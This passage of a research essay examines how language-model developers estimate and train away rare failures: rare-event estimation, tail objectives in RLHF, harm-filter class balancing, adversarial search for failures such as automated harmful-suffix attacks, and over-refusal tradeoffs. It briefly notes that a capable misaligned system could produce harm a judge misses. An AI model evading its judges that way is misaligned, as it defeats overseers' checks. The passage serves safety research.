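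Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast with their own estimates and found it accurate on unseen queries. They split the 7,725 reworded requests at random, using 30% for the test and 70% for the simulated deployment. Each request had 25 versions, so nearly every request in the deployment set also had versions in the test set. The result therefore shows that the forecast holds for new wordings of known requests, a much weaker finding than accuracy on new kinds of request.

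Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate the probability that a particular token is a model's top choice on a random input. The probabilities range from $10^{-5}$ down to $10^{-9}$, though only in models of one to four layers. Methods that search for inputs that trigger the event often found none and returned zero, which a developer could mistake for proof of safety. Their own method splits the event into more likely stages. For example, a probability of $10^{-9}$ can be split into nine stages with a one-in-ten chance each, and estimating a one-in-ten chance takes few samples.

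The staged method usually beat the best earlier one when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The earlier method, which tends to overestimate, did better when the scoring rule penalized underestimates heavily. Parulekar and Liu recommend choosing the estimator by how bad each kind of error would be. For an audit of catastrophic risk, this favors the method that tends to overestimate, since a missed failure can do far more harm than the extra investigation a false alarm causes.

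### Failures that training can act on

Rarity alone hinders average-reward training less than it hinders average-loss training of a classifier. Under the usual objective, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the reference model, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. A bad answer whose reward is 10 points below the typical one ends up about $e^{-10/\beta}$ times as probable as before, however rare it was. With $\beta=2$, the value Zhao and colleagues used for the larger of their two main test models, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would fall to about one in 1.5 million.

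In principle, the average objective already suppresses rare bad answers. In practice, training falls short because it rarely samples those answers, and an ordinary CVaR objective has the same problem. Zhao and colleagues add that CVaR also wastes samples, because training on only the worst 1% of answers discards the other 99%.

The score can also be wrong in either direction. If the reward model gives a dangerous answer a high score, that answer never enters the tail, and training makes it more probable. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned system could produce harmful behavior that a judge does not detect. The opposite error fills the tail with harmless answers. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous and the scorer mistakes one harmless answer in 1,000 for a dangerous one, there are about ten false alarms for every real failure. The chi-square DRO experiments on the Adult census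 data broke down in a similar way once there were enough wrong labels to fill the tail on their own.

### When "harmful" can serve as a class

A language model that writes free text has no fixed list of answers to balance, but class balancing, the baseline that matched or beat tail methods on most classifier benchmarks, can be used on a filter that sorts the model's outputs into harmful and harmless. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes such a filter, a language model fine-tuned to detect story continuations in which somebody gets injured. If one training example in 10,000 is harmful, class balancing raises the weight of the harmful class from 0.01% to 50%, and the developer doesn't have to tune a tail fraction.

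"Harmful" can be treated as a class when people can agree on the label, can judge each output by itself, and have enough different harmful examples for a model to learn from. Judging outputs one at a time misses the harm when an agent causes it through a series of steps that are each harmless. Repeating ten examples 1,000 times each gives them the right weight but adds no variety.

Even a good class label can hide a rare kind of harm. A category that makes up 1% of the harmful examples gets 0.5% of the weight after balancing, and the filter can miss all of it while its accuracy on the harmful class falls by only one point. Blond men within the blond class present the same problem, though they make up a larger share of their class. Balancing by category of harm would help if someone has named the categories.

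The closest equivalent for the model that writes the text is a balanced set of prompts, which requires labels only on the requests. Request labels are often easier to get than answer labels.

### The reweighting theorem and fine-tuning

Zhai and colleagues proved that example weights do not affect the final model if a linear or very wide network trains until it fits every example. Fine-tuning a pretrained language model may come close to this setting. For wide networks, the proof relies on nearly linear behavior, and *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested whether fine-tuning shows it. On 14 language tasks, it often did when the researchers rephrased the task as filling in a missing word in a prompt. They wanted to explain why a model with 100 million parameters can train on a couple dozen examples without overfitting, so the finding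 applies most naturally to small datasets and to the models of that time.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 500 fixed examples of good behavior, 20 of which concern a rare danger, and trains until the loss is almost zero. Giving those 20 examples ten times the weight would speed up learning them but might hardly change the final model. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) notes that earlier work with the cross-entropy loss, which language models also use, found that reweighting needed regularization to help.

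Ordinary fine-tuning usually stops before the example weights lose their effect, and reinforcement learning is even further from the theorem's setting. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers at every step, so there is no fixed set of examples to fit, and the penalty for diverging from the reference model keeps the parameters from growing without limit. The theorem is therefore a reason to doubt heavy weights on a small fixed dataset, but it has little bearing on tail selection in RLHF.

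The theorem also suggests adding training data, which Zhai and colleagues list as a way forward. New examples can change the end point of training, which putting more weight on old examples cannot do.

### Adding found failures to the training data

A developer can deliberately look for failures and add them to the training set. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* describes doing this in a loop, searching for harmful continuations that a filter missed and retraining the filter on them. Against attacks like those in its training data, the retrained filter missed fewer harmful texts and people took longer to find a new one that it missed, but it still failed on some.

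RePULSe, a method from Zhao and colleagues, automates the search for a text generator's bad answers by training a second model to write them. Besides their two-token example, they trained SmolLM-135M on answers of up to 20 tokens and Llama-3.2-1B on answers of up to 100, using 20,000 prompts that mixed attacks with ordinary requests. RePULSe gave a better tradeoff between average reward and the rate of very low-scoring answers than the baselines did, although for the smaller model only where that rate was already low.

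They also attacked ten unseen prompts with an algorithm that searches for a harmful suffix, and counted an attack as successful if any of 1,000 answers was bad. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, but with ten prompts, each one accounts for ten percentage points of a single training run's rate.

These experiments did not measure failure rates as low as those that matter most for deployment. The test of the Llama model covered 10,000 answers per run, so the lowest nonzero rate it could record was one in 10,000. Zhao and colleagues also expect the second model to get less signal when the first one starts out with few bad answers. If so, the method would be hardest to use on well-trained models, whose remaining failures are the rarest.

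Collecting failures turns a rare event into a rare group. Fifty failures in a dataset of 10,000 make up 0.5%, which is well within the range of the classifier benchmarks. The developer can then balance them, train on the tail or include them as they are. But none of this is possible for kinds of failure that no search has found, which are in the same position as the unseen attributes in Yang and colleagues' comparison.

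### False alarms and refusals

In language models, the counterpart to the tradeoff between worst-group accuracy and precision in Yang and colleagues' benchmark is over-refusal, where the model turns down harmless requests because they resemble dangerous ones. The tradeoff is worse for dangerous behavior than for subgroups because dangerous behavior is rarer. Suppose a filter checks a million answers, 100 of them dangerous. If it catches 95 of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or about 10,000 harmless answers, fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless answer in 10,000.

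Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a harmful answer does damage $H$ and a needless refusal does damage $C$, blocking is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds $C/(C+H)$. When a harmful answer is 10,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, that means blocking answers with a one-in-10,000 chance of being harmful, even though almost all of them will be fine. This argument favors tail objectives. Losing several points of average accuracy for a better score on blond men is hard to justify in many applications, but the same loss might be worthwhile if it prevented a catastrophe.

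The calculation assumes that the model refuses the right requests. A model that becomes more cautious about everything refuses more harmless requests and may still fail on the unusual wording that causes the harm.

### Known, scored and recurring failures

Tail objectives are most promising for failures that the developer already knows about, that the reward model scores correctly, and that appear in most large batches. The most encouraging classifier result is on MultiNLI, where the classes are nearly equal in size and group DRO clearly beat group balancing. Group DRO could similarly help with categories of harmful request that are equally common in training but differ in difficulty, because it would shift weight toward whichever category was doing worst. Rewards also grade failures by severity, so a tail of low rewards can separate a rude answer from a dangerous one, while a single "harmful"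 class treats them alike.

The MultiNLI result, however, required group labels on every training example. CVaR DRO, which doesn't need them, did far worse than average-loss training on the same dataset. A developer who has the labels can also use simpler tools, such as sampling more prompts from the weak category or training a filter for it. When failures are unknown, wrongly scored or too rare to occur in training, a tail objective has no examples to put weight on. The approach therefore has to be justified by its results on failures that simpler methods can also address.

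One possible argument for a tail objective is that it finds the current failures at every step, whereas categories take work to define and go out of date. The Waterbirds experiment with JTT's error set gives this argument only limited support, because updating the set frequently lowered worst-group accuracy and updating it occasionally hardly changed it.
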